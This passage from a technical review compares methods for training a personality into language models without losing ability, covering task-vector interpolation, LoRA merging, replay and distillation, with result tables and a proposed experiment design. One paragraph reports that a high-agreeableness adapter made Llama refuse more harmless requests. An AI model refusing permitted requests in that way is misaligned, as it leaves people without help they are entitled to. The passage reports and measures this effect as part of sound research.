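which at $\alpha=0.5$ leaves a quarter of the update. Anyone who wants to scale both factors should multiply each by $\sqrt{\alpha}$.

LoRA software usually has its own multiplier too, the ratio of a setting (also called alpha) to the rank. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) describes four persona adapters for Qwen3 4B with a rank of 32 and a setting of 64, so the software multiplies each product $BA$ by 2. Lowering the setting to 32 would move the weights halfway back to their original values.

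Combining two adapters requires similar care. The correct sum is $B_1A_1+B_2A_2$. Averaging the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately also produces the terms $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$, which neither training run ever learned. Stacking the factors avoids this:

$$c_1B_1A_1+c_2B_2A_2=\begin{bmatrix}c_1B_1 & c_2B_2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}A_1\\A_2\end{bmatrix}$$

The result is one adapter whose rank is the sum of their ranks. For example, four adapters of rank 32 become one of rank 128, and the alpha setting must rise to 256 to keep the multiplier, alpha divided by rank, at 2.

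### A dial for each personality trait

In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) tested whether changing $\alpha$ controls how strongly a model shows a character trait. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B into ten versions each, one for a high and one for a low level of each Big Five trait, using 10,000 dialogues written to show that level. They subtracted the original weights from each version's weights to get a task vector, then added that vector back at 20 values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 2.0.

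Each model answered the 44 items of a standard personality questionnaire as interview questions, and GPT-4o scored the traits by rating the answers from 1 to 5. Its ratings of 400 answers correlated at 0.92 with those of ten human raters. The original Llama scored 2.80 for extraversion. Full-strength training raised the score to 4.48 in the high-extraversion version and lowered it to 1.95 in the low-extraversion version.

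Across the 20 strengths, the correlation between $\alpha$ and the trait score was above 0.9. The vectors also covered a wide range of scores. Llama's agreeableness ran from 1.1 to 4.9, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 when the researchers steered individual neurons. Beyond $\alpha=1$, the traits kept getting stronger and became exaggerated. The disagreeable Llama wrote at $\alpha=1$ that it was only interested in people who could help it achieve its goals, and at $\alpha=2$ it called the reader "just a pawn in my game".

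The high correlation doesn't show that the trait is linear in $\alpha$. A trait that grew with $\alpha^2$ would have a correlation of 0.97 with $\alpha$ over the same 20 values, and it would weaken exactly as fast as the damage did as $\alpha$ fell. The interview's system prompt also instructed the model to imagine being a real person, so the scores measure how the model plays a person when asked to, which may differ from its default character. A second test also relied on self-description, counting types of words in a 300-word self-introduction.

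The evidence on general ability is weaker. It comes from AlpacaEval, in which an automated judge compares a model's answers to general instructions with those of a reference model. Scores barely changed when a single vector was scaled by factors from 0.1 to 2.0. But AlpacaEval doesn't test reasoning, and a fluent answer can win even if it contains a mistake.

The researchers also ran GSM8K problems through the original and fine-tuned models, but only to compare the models' internal activations. The activations were very similar, which the researchers took as a sign that the vectors do not affect general reasoning. But a single wrong digit can ruin a solution, so similar activations are a poor substitute for checking the answers. The researchers report no GSM8K accuracy, so this experiment does not show how the dial affects written mathematics.

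### Combining several traits

A character usually has more than one trait. Sun, Baek and Kim next added five vectors at once, one for each Big Five trait, in all 32 combinations of high and low. AlpacaEval scores fell when the five coefficients summed to more than 2.0, so they kept each coefficient between 0.1 and 0.4. They tried coefficients only up to 0.5, so they tested only one setting above the 2.0 limit.

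Control over each trait was much looser than with one vector. For Llama, the average correlation between the coefficients and the trait scores fell to about 0.58. Some of this fall is statistical, because the coefficients now covered a much narrower range, where the same noise lowers a correlation more. The researchers attribute the fall to interference, in which several vectors change the same weights in conflicting ways, and they tried two established remedies.

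**TIES** first sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero. For each weight, it then picks the direction, up or down, with the larger total change across the vectors, and averages only the changes in that direction. If three vectors would change a weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, TIES drops the last and averages the others to get +0.4, whereas plain averaging would give +0.2.

**DARE** deletes a random share $p$ of the changes in each vector and divides the rest by $1-p$. The researchers used $p=0.5$, which removed half the changes and doubled the others. Any two vectors then overlap on only a quarter of the weights.

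The table gives the average correlation between the intended strength of a trait and its measured strength:

| Method | Llama, interview | Llama, word use | Qwen, interview | Qwen, word use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Addition with DARE | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| TIES | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Neuron steering | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
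| System prompt | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

DARE helped both models on both measures. TIES alone made almost no difference to Llama's interview scores and made Qwen's much worse. This may be because a trait that is outvoted on many weights loses much of its effect. It's less clear why DARE works, because its random deletions don't alter the expected change to each weight. On average, the merged weights are the same as with plain addition. The researchers chose the settings for both methods by trying several and comparing the same kind of correlations, which probably inflates the results a little.

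An ordinary system prompt listing the desired adjectives worked better in the interviews than every kind of merging. This matters less to a developer who wants a default character, but it shows that adding five vectors is still a crude form of control.

### What else is in a task vector

If a vector contained only a trait, subtracting it from the original model should produce the opposite trait. When Sun, Baek and Kim tried this, subtracting the high-extraversion vector lowered Llama's extraversion from 2.80 to 1.35, as expected. They also claim that subtracting a low-trait vector raised the trait, but their figures don't support this. Subtracting the low-openness vector lowered openness from 4.24 to 3.44, and the other four traits fell as well. Some answers now contained disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings".

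The likely explanation is that all ten vectors share a large component. Every training dialogue taught the model to chat like a person with feelings, whatever the trait, and subtracting any vector removes some of that. A simple calculation gives an idea of the size. Suppose the high and low vectors for a trait are $c+t$ and $c-t$, where $c$ is the shared part, $t$ is the trait and the two are at right angles. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for right angles) is then

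$$\frac{\|c\|^2-\|t\|^2}{\|c\|^2+\|t\|^2}.$$

The researchers found similarities above 0.3 across the vectors. At exactly 0.3, the shared part would make up 65% of each vector's squared length. Interpolation scales the whole vector, so a developer who turns a trait down also turns down everything else the model learned from the character data.

### Moving a character to another model

A developer may already have a model tuned for some other purpose and want to add a character without retraining. Sun, Baek and Kim tested this with several models fine-tuned from the same Llama 3.1 8B. The formula was

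$$\theta_{\text{original}}+0.6\,\delta_{\text{other}}+1.4\,\delta_{\text{trait}},$$

where $\delta_{\text{other}}$ is the task vector of the separately tuned model.

The traits transferred well. A model trained to play Beethoven scored 2.4 for extraversion, and 3.9 after the researchers added the high-extraversion vector. When asked whether it was ever shy, the original model recalled an isolated childhood, while the merged model answered, "Shy? Me? I am not shy." Vectors trained on English dialogues also shifted the personality of a Korean model and a Chinese one. Raising extraversion worked better than lowering it. The Korean model's score went from 3.15 to 4.44 with the high vector, but only to 3.00 with the low one.

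Adding a trait slightly reduced the Korean model's performance on a translated AlpacaEval and the image understanding of a vision-language model. Some of this loss may come from the merging formula rather than the trait vectors, because the formula keeps only 60% of each model's own fine-tuning. Testing each model with its task vector scaled to 0.6 and no trait added would separate the two causes.

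This suggests protecting a skill such as mathematics by training it separately from the character and then adding the two task vectors. However, none of these transfer tests measured mathematics, and the method requires both models to start from the same weights.

### Adapters for the Big Five

*Persona Cartography* (2026) comes closer to measuring character and ability together. The researchers used a modified version of Maiya and colleagues' recipe to train separate rank-64 LoRA adapters for high and low levels of each Big Five trait. They did this for six instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion weights. They then scaled the adapters, added them together and gave them negative coefficients.

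At normal strength, each adapter changed its own trait more than any other, with little or no loss of ability. Combining adapters also worked fairly well. When Llama 3.1 8B used adapters for low conscientiousness and high extraversion together, each trait's score was close to its score with that trait's adapter alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

A combination of adapters could work better than either one alone. The high-agreeableness adapter made Llama less likely to comply with harmful requests disguised as harmless, but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Adding a high-conscientiousness adapter kept the safety improvement with few extra refusals.

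To measure the loss of ability, the researchers gave Llama five adapters, one for each trait, at random strengths and plotted MMLU scores against the sum of the strengths. Scores usually dropped little up to a sum of about 2. Above that, losses were more likely, but they depended on which adapters were involved and were only loosely related to the sum.

Sun, Baek and Kim also put the limit at 2.0 for the same Llama model, but this may be a coincidence. The two studies used different training methods, so a coefficient of 1 doesn't represent the same amount of change in each. Coefficients with the same sum can also move the weights different distances. Five vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, each with a coefficient of 0.4, move the weights 0.89 of one vector's length, while a single vector with a coefficient of 2.0 moves them twice its length.

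Larger models lost much less on MMLU at the same strengths. This is encouraging, since most of the experiments on character training use small models. But the researchers tested every model except Llama 3.1 8B only on MMLU and a personality questionnaire. They also tested Llama on GSM8K, but they list it among their multiple-choice tests, so the model may not have had to write out its working. They therefore didn't measure how interpolation affects a character-trained model's long solutions either.

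The researchers also cut the rank of trained adapters from 64 to as low as 1. Traits and performance held up well, although a rank-1 adapter has only a sixty-fourth as many numbers as a rank-64 one. Much of a simple trait may therefore lie along a single direction in each matrix. It would be useful to know whether removing the other 63 directions also removes damage from fine-tuning, but a character richer than "high extraversion" might need some of them. The researchers say they haven't established how the effect varies between traits, or whether training at such a low rank works as well as compressing afterwards.

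Negative coefficients worked better than they had for Sun, Baek and Kim. When Gemma 3 27B was given a series of impossible puzzles, its responses expressed frustration and begged for help. Applying a high-neuroticism adapter with a negative coefficient reduced this behavior about as well as applying the low-neuroticism adapter. The high and low adapters for each trait also pointed in partly opposite directions in weight space, whereas Sun, Baek and Kim's vectors all had positive similarity to one another.

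The difference probably comes from the training data. In *Persona Cartography*, the same teacher model wrote both the preferred and the rejected answer in each DPO pair, so the answers differed mainly in the trait. When the researchers instead had the student write the rejected answer, as Maiya and colleagues had done, the adapters opposed each other less cleanly. Pairs whose answers differ mainly in the trait may therefore be easier to learn from and also produce task vectors that are safer to scale.

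Even these adapters encoded more than the trait. The researchers trained a control adapter with a constitution that told the model not to vary on any of the Big Five. When a user wrongly told Llama that it had made a mistake, this adapter still raised the rate of needless apologies almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. Either the constitution or another part of the training recipe pushed the model towards some personality.

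The researchers tried to subtract this unwanted component from the adapters. They found a direction in weight space that separated the original model from all ten adapters and moved the adapters back along it, but the traits disappeared. The traits seem to depend on whatever the adapters share, so the split into $c$ and $t$ is too simple.

### Favourable and unfavourable results from other fine-tuning

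Researchers interpolated weights long before anyone used the method on a character. In 2022, WiSE-FT averaged an image classifier's weights from before and after fine-tuning to keep it accurate on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* cites later work by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which averaging models also reduced the "alignment tax", the loss of abilities that language models suffer when developers train them on human feedback.

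In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics or medicine, using LoRA and several other methods that train few weights. They measured general ability with IFEval, trivia questions and BIG-Bench Hard. A rank-16 LoRA adapter raised the average mathematics score by 9.6 points but lowered the general-ability score by 12.1.

They then tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9. For many methods, the best trade-off was at about 0.2 to 0.3, where the model kept nearly all of its new skill and recovered much of its general ability. They give exact scores for orthogonal fine-tuning, a method that rotates the weights instead of adding to them. Here $\alpha$ scales the numbers that generate the rotation, so the path isn't quite a straight line. The scores are percentages:

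| $\alpha$ | Mathematics | General ability after mathematics | Medicine | General ability after medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 35.3 | 47.0 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| 0.4 | 48.1 | 47.5 | 48.8 | 48.2 |
| 0.8 | 46.9 | 44.8 | 49.2 | 45.8 |
| 1.0 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 48.6 | 42.4 |

At 0.4, the model did slightly better than the fully trained one at both new skills and lost none of its general abilities. Huang and colleagues call this "overshoot", meaning that fine-tuning had gone past the best point.

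*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* reached a much less favourable conclusion, that merging does not yet reliably reduce forgetting. Its researchers took three publicly released models, one for coding and two trained on long reasoning traces, and merged each with the checkpoint it had started from. (Their $\alpha$ is the weight on the original model, the reverse of the convention here.) Adding even a little of the original worsened the coding model's performance and severely worsened that of one reasoning model. The other reasoning model gained slightly overall but still got a moderate share of questions wrong that it had previously got right.

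They suggest two reasons for the poor results. They merged only two models, while other researchers often merge eight or more, and their models' weights had probably drifted further apart. Huang and colleagues also used only two sets of weights and got good results, so the drift seems the better explanation. The coding model had been pretrained further on web-scale text, while Huang and colleagues trained only small adapters. The quadratic approximation is much more likely to hold over the shorter distance that their weights moved.

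The studies also used different comparisons. Huang and colleagues checked whether a merged model regained the original's general scores. The larger study mainly compared merged models with the fully trained model, so a merged model that lost some of its new reasoning skill counted as having forgotten. Models in the larger study could also write up to 32,768 tokens, which left many more chances for a slightly disturbed reasoning process to fail.

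### What this means for a character

Character training is closer to the favourable case in how far it moves the weights. Maiya and colleagues trained adapters on far less text than web-scale pretraining uses. The personality vectors also behave smoothly up to double strength, which suggests that there is no barrier along the line, at least for the traits themselves.

However, Huang and colleagues' best values of $\alpha$ probably won't carry over to character training. Their original model was purely pretrained, and some of its gain in mathematics may have come from learning to set out answers properly, which could take only a small change to the weights. Its mathematical skill had reached its full level by $\alpha=0.4$ or earlier. A personality trait keeps growing as $\alpha$ increases past 1, so an $\alpha$ of 0.25 might leave only a quarter of the character.

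Their interpolation curves also don't cover an instruction-tuned model, the usual starting point for a character. When they fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics with LoRA, it got worse at both mathematics and general tasks at every rank they tried. There was therefore no gain in mathematics for interpolation to preserve, though it might still have reduced the decline in performance.

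In Huang and colleagues' experiments, general ability usually fell early in training, before the model gained the new skill. When they interpolated from the original weights to the final ones, the skill improved first and general ability dropped later. Training fully and then moving partway back toward the original weights could therefore preserve more general ability than stopping training early, even at the same level of skill. If the same is true of a character, developers could deliberately train it a little too strongly and then scale it down.

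In *Fusian* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3 14B towards a personality trait, saved LoRA adapters along the way, and scored each on a personality test. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small network that blends the saved adapters to match any requested intensity. This gives finer control than a single $\alpha$, but the network is rewarded for matching a trait score, and nothing in that reward discourages blends that harm reasoning. Adding an ability score to the reward would be a natural change.

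Developers could also scale some layers more than others. Huang and colleagues noticed that orthogonal fine-tuning rotated the later layers much more than the early ones. Shrinking the larger rotations to match those in the early layers preserved the new skills and restored most or all of the lost general ability, without a search for the best overall $\alpha$. This could backfire for a character, because Sun, Baek and Kim found that their personality models' activations differed most from the original model's in the later layers. Shrinking the changes there might remove the character first.

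A developer has to test ability and persona strength at a range of $\alpha$ values. A trait that survives in ordinary chat at $\alpha=0.6$ could be missing from emails or long conversations. Choosing the best of nine values on one set of problems also favours values that scored well by chance, so the developer should choose $\alpha$ on one set of problems and prompts, then report the scores from another.

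## Comparing and combining the methods

No published study seems to have applied replay, distillation and interpolation to the same model with the same character data. The closest comparisons come from studies that trained models on speech, facts or new kinds of text. Replay usually did best, but the researchers often barely tuned the other methods.

### Replay and merging in a speech model

*Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training* (Hsiao, Lu and colleagues, Interspeech 2025) describes teaching Llama 3.2 11B to listen and speak. The model learned to transcribe speech, then to read text aloud, and finally to answer spoken questions aloud. To limit forgetting, the researchers tried merging the final weights with earlier ones, scaling down the LoRA adapter, and replay, which added a sample of every earlier dataset and of general text instructions to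 each stage. Each sample equaled 0.5% of that stage's data. The table gives percentage scores on one of their three question sets.

| Strategy | Typed questions | IFEval | Spoken questions, text answers | Spoken questions, spoken answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.0 | 67.1 | | |
| No protection | 14.3 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Linear merging | 19.3 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| Scaled adapter | 16.0 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
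| Replay | 66.3 | 47.5 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| Replay, then merging | 68.0 | 50.3 | 44.7 | 16.7 |
| Replay, then scaling | 68.7 | 49.0 | 50.7 | 28.7 |

Replay did much better than the other two methods, but those methods were barely tested. The merged model gave 90% of the weight to the final checkpoint and only 2% to the original. The scaled adapter in the table ran at 88% of its normal strength, and the researchers tried only one other setting, 94%. They had also trained the embeddings, the output layers and the last five self-attention layers in full, and scaling an adapter doesn't undo those changes.

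The result may not carry over to character training. The model had to learn 10,000 new speech tokens and lost most of its ability with text, a far greater loss than in most character experiments. Replay also rescued the new skill, because answering a spoken question takes the same knowledge as answering a typed one. A character doesn't depend on general knowledge in that way, and replaying answers in a neutral voice would train the model away from the character's voice.

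Merging after replay raised the typed-question score by 1.7 points, which could easily be noise, but cut correct spoken answers from 28.7% to 16.7%. Evidently, even a merge that mostly keeps the trained weights can remove much of a new behaviour.

### Replay and interpolation at equal adaptation

*Model Merging*, a 2026 overview of the field, describes merging a fine-tuned model with its original as common but perhaps less systematically studied than other uses of merging. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide unusually good data on it in *Replay on Demand*. They continued pretraining Nemotron and Qwen models on about 12 billion tokens of legal or German text, with several fixed shares of replay. They also interpolated between each original model and the version trained without replay, at $\alpha$ values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

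They report how well every version predicted new legal or German text, so we can pair versions that adapted almost equally. Each interpolated model in the table has an $\alpha$ of 0.8, and its loss on the new text is within 0.002 of that of the model it is paired with. The last three columns show the points lost on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and languages.

| Model and text | Replay share | No protection | Replay | Interpolation |
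|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 12B, legal | 20% | 12.2 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Nemotron 12B, German | 32% | 9.6 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, legal | 10% | 14.7 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, German | 32% | 10.8 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, German | 32% | 19.7 | 7.9 | 12.2 |

Replay did better in all five pairs, but the gap was more than about a point only in the smallest model. The researchers trained each version once, so the small gaps could be due to chance.

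Interpolation looks worse when measured by the models' loss on general text, which rose by 0.29 to 0.41, compared with only 0.02 to 0.08 for replay. The multiple-choice tests may have missed some of this damage, and the researchers didn't test long written answers.

At a lower $\alpha$ of 0.6, the German Nemotron model kept 83% of its adaptation but only 22% of the damage to its test scores. It had been trained on 12 billion tokens, so how far the weights moved can't alone explain why merging failed for the reasoning models discussed earlier. Those models had to write long answers, which may matter more.

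Thede and colleagues also propose a method that adjusts replay during training. At each step, it scores general examples by how much their loss has risen since training began, and new examples by how much the model still has to learn from them. The highest-scoring examples of either kind go into the next batch. On legal text, Nemotron adapted as well as with 10% fixed replay but lost 4.9 points instead of 6.7. With Qwen, whose original training data wasn't available, the advantage on the tests was smaller or absent.

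This method could weaken the character. If the replay pool contains neutral chat, a sarcastic model will have a high loss on it because the model has learned to be sarcastic. The method would treat that loss as forgetting and replay the neutral chat more often. Limiting the pool to mathematics, code and tool calls should reduce the problem, although nobody has tested this.

### Replay and self-distillation on new facts

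In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) report the broadest comparison in text models. They taught new facts from engineering or biomedical texts to three instruction-tuned models with about three to four billion weights. In their replay method, the original model answers 9,600 general instructions once. During fine-tuning, a KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on those answers close to the original's.

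The numbers in the table are averages over all six combinations of model and subject. "Learned" is the gain in points on questions about the new facts. "Lost" is the average drop on IFEval, MMLU, MATH-500, HumanEval+ and BIG-Bench Hard. RAFT, explained below, combines two kinds of distillation.

| Method | Learned | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| SFT with LoRA | 5.1 | 13.7 |
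| Answers rewritten by the model | 12.7 | 11.5 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 8.5 | 14.2 |
| RAFT | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Replay of a public dataset's answers | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| Replay of the model's own answers | 15.5 | 2.4 |

Replaying the model's own answers preserved far more ability than any other method and barely reduced learning. In three training runs each of replay, rewriting and RAFT, replay had the better balance between learning and loss of ability in 35 of 36 comparisons.

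Short replayed answers may also protect longer solutions. In this experiment, ordinary SFT lowered MATH-500 scores by 28 points, while replay lowered them by 0.2, even though no replayed answer was longer than 512 tokens. A fifth of the replay prompts were mathematics problems, which probably helped. The models wrote these answers with reasoning mode off, so we can't tell whether replay protects long private reasoning.

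Shi and colleagues then applied the same penalty to different text. The average loss was 20.6 points when they applied it to the answers containing the new facts, and 9.2 when they applied it to text the model had generated outside the chat format. Using text outside the chat format instead of neutral chat might protect a character, but it might also weaken instruction following considerably. IFEval fell by 14.2 points with this text, compared with 2.6 when the penalty covered the model's own chat answers.

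Replay's large lead may not hold in character training, where neutral chat answers conflict with what the model is learning. The researchers tuned replay's strength on two of the six combinations but left tuning the other methods as an open question. The replay prompts also covered the same broad skills as most of the tests.

On-policy self-distillation did much worse here than in the original experiments. Zhu and colleagues also got a poor result when they used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on tool use. The model's average score on five general tests stayed at 66.0%, but its accuracy on new tool-use questions fell from 52.6% to 35.1%, while ordinary SFT raised it to 66.0%. Self-distillation improved tool-use accuracy for the other three models, so its settings may have suited Llama badly.

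### RAFT: rewriting and distillation together

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RAFT*, combined the two distillation approaches. Rewriting makes the training answers more familiar to the model but doesn't control what it writes after training. On-policy distillation controls what it writes but can hold it too close to the original. RAFT prepares the answers as follows:

1. The original model rewrites each reference answer.
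2. A text-embedding model compares the rewrite with the reference. If their meanings differ too much, the reference goes into the training set unchanged.
3. Otherwise, another language model fuses the two answers into one. It makes several attempts, and judge models choose the best.

The student then trains on these answers by SFT. It also writes its own answers, and the original model, which sees the fused answer in its prompt, scores every token. The total loss is

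$$L=L_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda L_{\text{KL}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\text{recent average of }L_{\text{SFT}}}{\text{recent average of }L_{\text{KL}}}.$$

If the SFT loss has averaged 1.2 and the KL loss 0.3, $\lambda$ is 4, so each term contributes about 1.2. This balances the sizes of the losses, but not necessarily of their gradients.

The researchers tested the components on SmolLM3 3B. These figures are percentages averaged over law, science and culture. MS-Bench is a set of open-ended questions, and other models grade the answers.

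| Version | New subject | MS-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.4 | 68.0 | 31.2 |
| SFT on reference answers | 11.4 | 61.2 | 24.6 |
| SFT on fused answers | 12.8 | 64.0 | 26.9 |
| Fused answers and distillation | 17.0 | 66.7 | 31.1 |

Each addition helped, and together they restored almost all of the lost IFEval score. But no experiment combined distillation with the reference answers, so we can't tell whether distillation needed the fused answers or would have done as well without them.

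The evidence for learning is also weak. Judging by the percentages, the culture and science tests had only about 60 questions each. Adding distillation raised the culture score from 14.8% to 19.7%, or about three more correct answers. The adaptive $\lambda$ scored 19.7% on the same test, compared with 16.7% and 15.0% for fixed values of 0.1 and 1, a difference of two or three questions.

In a later comparison by Shi and colleagues, all of whom had worked on RAFT, models trained with RAFT learned 3.4 points more than those trained with rewriting alone but lost 2.4 points more general ability. The combination seems to have helped the models learn without adding any protection, probably because RAFT distils only on prompts from the new subject, while the replay method applies its penalty to general instructions.

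RAFT would need changes for character training. The fusion step brings in another model's writing, which rewriting was meant to avoid, and it could blend a distinctive voice with a neutral one. The embedding filter compares meaning, so a rewrite that kept a sarcastic character's advice but dropped the sarcasm might pass.

### Which combinations should add up

No experiment has tested the combinations below on a default character, so this is reasoning from how the methods work.

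Self-written character answers and replayed mathematics should complement each other. The character answers limit the damage from training on a style foreign to the model on everyday prompts, and the replay corrects any drift on mathematics. Because the two sets of prompts differ, the replay is less likely to weaken the character.

Rewriting and interpolation probably prevent much of the same damage, so interpolating helps less after rewriting. Suppose unprotected training lowers ability by ten points and rewriting reduces the loss to two. If damage grows with $\alpha^2$, interpolating to $\alpha = 0.8$ removes 36% of the remaining damage, which is 3.6 points without rewriting but only 0.7 points with it. In both cases, the developer gives up about a fifth of the character.

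Replay of neutral chat and distillation from the unprompted original model also overlap, since both pull ordinary answers back towards the original voice. Using both could weaken the character further without repairing any more damage. They might still work well in sequence if the first failed to restore a particular ability, such as tool use, and the second used only prompts that exercise it.

A developer can check whether the benefits of two methods add up by training four versions: one with neither method, one with each method alone, and one with both. If replay saves five points, rewriting saves four, and the pair saves five, then adding rewriting to replay has no further benefit. The comparison is meaningful only if all four versions have the same persona strength.

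### Evidence that includes a persona

Most comparisons that measure personas are about role-play. *OSPD* (2026) reports that on-policy self-distillation substantially outperformed SFT on three role-play benchmarks and matched or beat reinforcement learning. The method needed no outside teacher or reward model. This supports the KuaiRP finding that distillation can teach a role well.

*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) sets a better precedent for measurement. It compares SFT, distillation from larger models, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The tests include GSM8K, MATH-500 and a measure of how consistently a model plays an assigned persona. But the personas come from prompts, so the study doesn't measure how well a model keeps a default character.

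The table sets out what each method needs and what researchers have tested.

| | Replay | Rewriting or prompt distillation | On-policy distillation | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | General prompts, ideally answered by the original model | Character answers to rewrite, or a character description and prompts | Prompts and a teacher that plays the character | None for merging, but test prompts for choosing $\alpha$ |
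| Extra compute | About double the training if half the data is replay | A round of generation before training | About 2.5 times the computation of SFT | Testing only |
| Access to weights | Fine-tuning access; a KL penalty also needs the original's token probabilities | Fine-tuning access and the original model's answers | Trainable student and the teacher's token probabilities | Both sets of weights, or a separate adapter |
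| Strength adjustable after training | No | No | No | Yes |
| Evidence on reasoning | Good, including MATH-500 (Shi and colleagues) | Mixed; little or no MATH-500 loss with a pirate style | Mixed; no long mathematics with a character | Good on short tests, poor for some reasoning models |
| Evidence on persona strength | Neutral data slightly weakened prompted roles (Cheng and colleagues) | The model's own rewrites taught weaker values | Good for prompted roles (KuaiRP, *OSPD*) | Good for Big Five traits |
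| Both on the same models | None known | GPQA and values, in a small Qwen model | Tool use and roles, but not reasoning (KuaiRP) | Personality, MMLU and GSM8K, but not long mathematics (*Persona Cartography*) |

After training a model with any of the first three methods, a developer can still adjust it by interpolation. RAFT needs everything listed in both distillation columns, plus a fusion model and judges. In Shi and colleagues' biomedical experiments, RAFT took at least 4.8 hours of GPU time per model, compared with at most 2.2 for replay.

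### A fair test

A fair test would give every method the same instruction-tuned model, character description, prompts and reference answers, then let each method transform this material as it normally does. It would be useful to test at least two characters: one that mainly changes the model's voice, such as a humorous character, and one that could interfere with careful work, such as an impulsive character.

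The experimenters should try each method at several settings, because results from a single setting may mostly reflect how strongly the method pulls the model towards the original. The main setting for replay is the share of training tokens that come from replayed data. For rewriting, it could be the share of answers that the model rewrites, and for interpolation it is $\alpha$. On-policy distillation has no single equivalent, but they could vary the length of training. Each method also needs its own learning-rate search, with the same number of trial runs for every method.

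The baselines should include models trained with a lower learning rate or stopped early, as well as a standard unprotected model. Both changes preserve ability by training the character less, and they take almost no extra effort. A protective method is only worth using if it preserves more ability than these simple options at the same persona strength.

The experimenters would plot mathematics scores against $P$, the share of the character that survives, and compare the methods at a fixed $P$ such as 0.8. Suppose replay scores 41% at a $P$ of 0.92 and 47% at 0.75, while interpolation scores 42% at 0.85 and 48% at 0.70. Interpolation has the highest single score, but if we draw a straight line between each method's two points, replay scores about 45% at a $P$ of 0.8 and interpolation 44%. Comparing the methods at several values of $P$ would show whether the ranking changes for a milder or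 stronger character.

The math tests should include MATH-500 and harder competition problems, with an output limit high enough for the model to finish its solutions. Answer length is also worth recording, because in Shi and colleagues' experiments the models whose answers shortened most also tended to lose the most accuracy. The other tests of ability and character can be the ones described earlier.

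Each method needs several runs with different seeds, and each run should repeat the data generation as well as the training. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, three runs per method give a standard error of about 1.2 points for the difference between two methods, so a two-point difference would be inconclusive. Ten runs per method would reduce the standard error to about 0.7 points.

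This comparison is practical for a small model. With five settings and three seeds, replay, rewriting, on-policy distillation and the unprotected baseline each need 15 training runs, or 60 in total per character before the learning-rate searches. Interpolation can reuse the unprotected runs. The experimenters should report final scores on problems and prompts they didn't use for tuning, along with the total computing time for each method.
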